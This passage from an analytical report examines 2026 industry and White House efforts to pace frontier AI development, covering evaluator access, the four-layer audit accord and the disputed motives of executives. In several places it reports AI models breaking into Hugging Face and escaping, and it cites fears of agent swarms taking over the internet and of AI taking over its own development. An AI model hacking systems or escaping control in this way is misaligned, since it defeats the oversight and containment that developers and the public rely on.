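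John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a public statement can therefore do more for coordination than the same opinions held privately. Signatures from employees of rival companies may also reduce the fear that those companies are full of people committed to racing, though most employees don't decide how fast their company builds.

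Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. Earlier that week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. Amodei wrote that proposals to slow down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Since then, he wrote, AI had begun speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

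Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Their replies, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, committed them to different things:

- Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote only "Dario is right."
- Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.
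- Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to be worked out, and linked it to Google DeepMind's own call for an industry standards body.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

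Governments were less welcoming. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

On September 29, Trump nevertheless signed an accord on AI safety at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

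### What the essay and the accord commit anyone to

Amodei's essay proposes three steps, but Anthropic promised to take only the first, admitting embedded evaluators, regardless of what others did. The second, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, depends on other companies in democratic countries and probably on their governments. The third depends on authoritarian governments too. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and he gives no figure for how fast is too fast. Anthropic therefore made no promise about speed that a rival could accuse it of breaking.

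The promise about evaluators was specific enough to check. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after the essay, and OpenAI announced its narrower arrangements 65 days after. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's statement prompting another to make a matching promise that could be checked. It concerned monitoring, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than falling behind.

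The White House accord asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits", quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
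- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words in the accord and finds no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it. Under the accord, companies "should" adopt the four layers, but each signatory also commits to doing so whether or not the law requires it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* adds that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A developer could therefore comply by hiring a lenient auditor.

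The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says that the four layers go little further than what leading developers had already promised. It says the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards could be the most important part of the accord if it worked as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for. But the accord has no legal force, so it can't stop consumers from suing, and four had already sued.

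The accord became easier to check on December 3, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

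The promises about monitoring have become more specific since 2023, while those about speed have stayed vague, conditional or absent.

| Date | Statement | On speed | What outsiders could check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Nothing | Disclosures about testing and security |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No development or deployment if the company can't reduce the risks enough | Published risk policies |
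| January 2026 | Hassabis and Amodei at Davos | A preference for slowing if others do | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Employees' statement | A request for tools to set the pace | Nothing |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei's essay | A proposal without a figure | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Nothing | Auditors and board committees |

### Whether anyone slowed down

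On November 30, shortly after Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

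This is more than OpenAI's two-week pause in August, but it is small beside the recent acceleration. If a company progressing at 1.9 times its former rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic, stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would still make

1.9 × 46/52 = 1.68

times as much progress in that year as it used to. At 1.5, the lower end of METR's range, it would make about a third more than before. The real effect of the delay is probably smaller, because a company can keep improving its existing models while it waits to start training a new one.

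It's hard to tell whether talk caused any of these delays. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face breach, weeks before Amodei's essay. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons for waiting, and might have waited even if nobody had said anything about pacing. OpenAI reported in November that its new safety requirements were slowing releases, but developers kept releasing new models throughout the autumn.

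Release dates are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. Suppose a developer's internal models improve at a constant rate, but over four months it lengthens the wait before release from two months to four. Outsiders see only two months' worth of progress in that time, so development seems to have slowed by half, when its pace hasn't changed and the public has fallen two months further behind.

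A drop in releases could therefore mean that developers had become more careful, or that they had followed Musk's suggestion and kept new capabilities to themselves. Withholding a model prevents criminals from using it, but the model can still help build its successor, and it can still escape, as OpenAI's did.

METR's estimate for Anthropic ends in October, too early to show much effect from an essay published in mid-September. Nobody has published a comparable series for Google, Meta or xAI. Even a longer series would not show how fast the companies would have moved if their executives had stayed silent. A speed limit would also need a measure of speed, and developers have not yet agreed on one. Anthropic published a paper in December on measuring capabilities for this purpose.

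### The dispute over motives

#### Moving to a better equilibrium

Amodei argues for coordination on the grounds that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, and that no developer would lose its commercial position in a coordinated slowdown. In the running example, this corresponds to both developers switching from Fast to Careful, which leaves their market shares unchanged. The employees' statement and the Davos remarks are based on the same reasoning.

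Altman's quick offer to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account. But no developer has yet said it will slow to a particular pace if a named rival does. Saying so would be the most direct way to reach the better equilibrium.

Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other developers will struggle to catch up. If so, the game is close to the two-developer version, where promises are more likely to work than with five.

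#### Talk that changes nothing

According to AI Central, the accord's terms fall short of what any of its signatories had publicly demanded that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that the companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

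On this view, the executives' statements are cheap talk in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone promises restraint but nobody practises it. Musk's prediction that research wouldn't slow supports this view and is unusually frank for a participant. The arrival of embedded evaluators counts against the claim that nothing changed, but not against the narrower claim that no developer's speed changed, which the public evidence can't yet settle.

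#### Marketing to investors and customers

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. Quartz had already said that Amodei's January essay read partly like "a positioning statement".

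The timing of the warnings looks less suspicious over a longer period. Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023, years before the share offering, that AI could be "misused on a grand scale", and he asked for stricter rules in November 2026, after the offering. Warnings meant only to sell the shares should have stopped after the sale. This doesn't rule out marketing to customers and staff, which continues after a share sale.

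The share price doesn't help in choosing between these accounts. Investors might pay less for a company that means to slow down, or they might pay more if they thought its rivals would slow down as well, because all the companies would save on chips and staff while keeping their market share. US securities law also gives a company selling shares a reason to describe its risks fully, since investors can sue over what it leaves out.

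What developers told investors may have weakened their warnings to rivals. In the general version of the two-speed game, with w = 0.8 and D = 100, raising the prize from 100 to 300 moves the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from p = 0.17 to 0.26. A developer that advertises both the danger and a $30 trillion market may therefore leave its rivals no more willing to hold back than before.

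Amodei accepts that safety brings commercial benefits and treats them as the means of improving the industry. In the second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei says other companies then became "much more interested" in those practices, and calls this a race to the top. If this is right, marketing and sincerity don't conflict, because a company that wins staff by being careful gives its rivals a reason to be careful too. The evidence is Amodei's recollection, and it concerns individual practices, most of which would be a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than slowing down.

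#### Protection of the leading companies

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar argument about the September essay, saying that heavy regulation would strangle new companies that can't afford to comply. AI Central makes this argument about the accord, saying that the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so if Congress turned the four layers into law, the cost would fall mainly on competitors that have none of these.

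The argument has some force because the cost of an audit doesn't grow in proportion to a company's revenue. If auditors and an internal team cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 4 percent for one with $500 million.

Critics and rivals also have reason to ask who the evaluators are. The American Conservative notes that METR receives funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be another evaluator. Hot Air goes further, arguing that Anthropic's proposals would put the whole industry under the control of its associates. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published unwelcome conclusions about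 Anthropic.

Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, whose strictest duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have opposed that exemption. The law could still protect Anthropic from middle-sized rivals and from companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download.

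Support for speed limits reveals more about a company's motives than support for audits. An audit requirement raises every company's costs and may keep new ones out, whereas a limit on how fast the most advanced models can improve mainly holds back the leader and gives followers time to catch up. An incumbent that only wanted to protect its position should want audits without the limit. Amodei's November principles include both, which is evidence against the simplest accusation, that he supports regulation only to protect Anthropic's position. The details would matter, though, because a limit that also applied to companies behind the frontier would preserve the current ranking.

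#### Evidence that would separate the accounts

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same company. A chief executive may believe in the danger, enjoy the publicity and prefer rules that suit the company. But the accounts lead to different predictions about what a developer will do next.

| Account | What a developer would do | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better equilibrium | Slow down when it learns that its rivals have, and speed up if they haven't | Companies matched each other on evaluators, but not yet on speed |
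| Talk that changes nothing | Keep the same pace whatever its rivals say or do | Anthropic sped up until at least October, then announced a six-week delay |
| Marketing | Warn most when it is raising money, and choose delays that customers notice | Amodei's warnings began years before Anthropic's share offering and continued after it |
| Protection of incumbents | Support duties that weigh on smaller rivals, and oppose limits that bind only the leaders | Anthropic supported an exemption for smaller companies and proposed speed limits |

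Evaluators' reports could test the predictions about speed if they cover several developers at the same time. Motives are harder to observe, but investigators may soon have evidence about them. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission disclosed on September 30 an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their AI agents and disclose incidents. The commission plans to demand documents and compel testimony from executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR.

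The consumers' antitrust suit could also force the companies to hand over internal records. Training schedules from before and after September 12 would be especially useful. If a company had planned a delay before the essay appeared, the delay can't have been a response to what its rivals said. If it postponed a training run only after a competitor had agreed to hold back too, that would be the best evidence so far that talk had slowed a developer.
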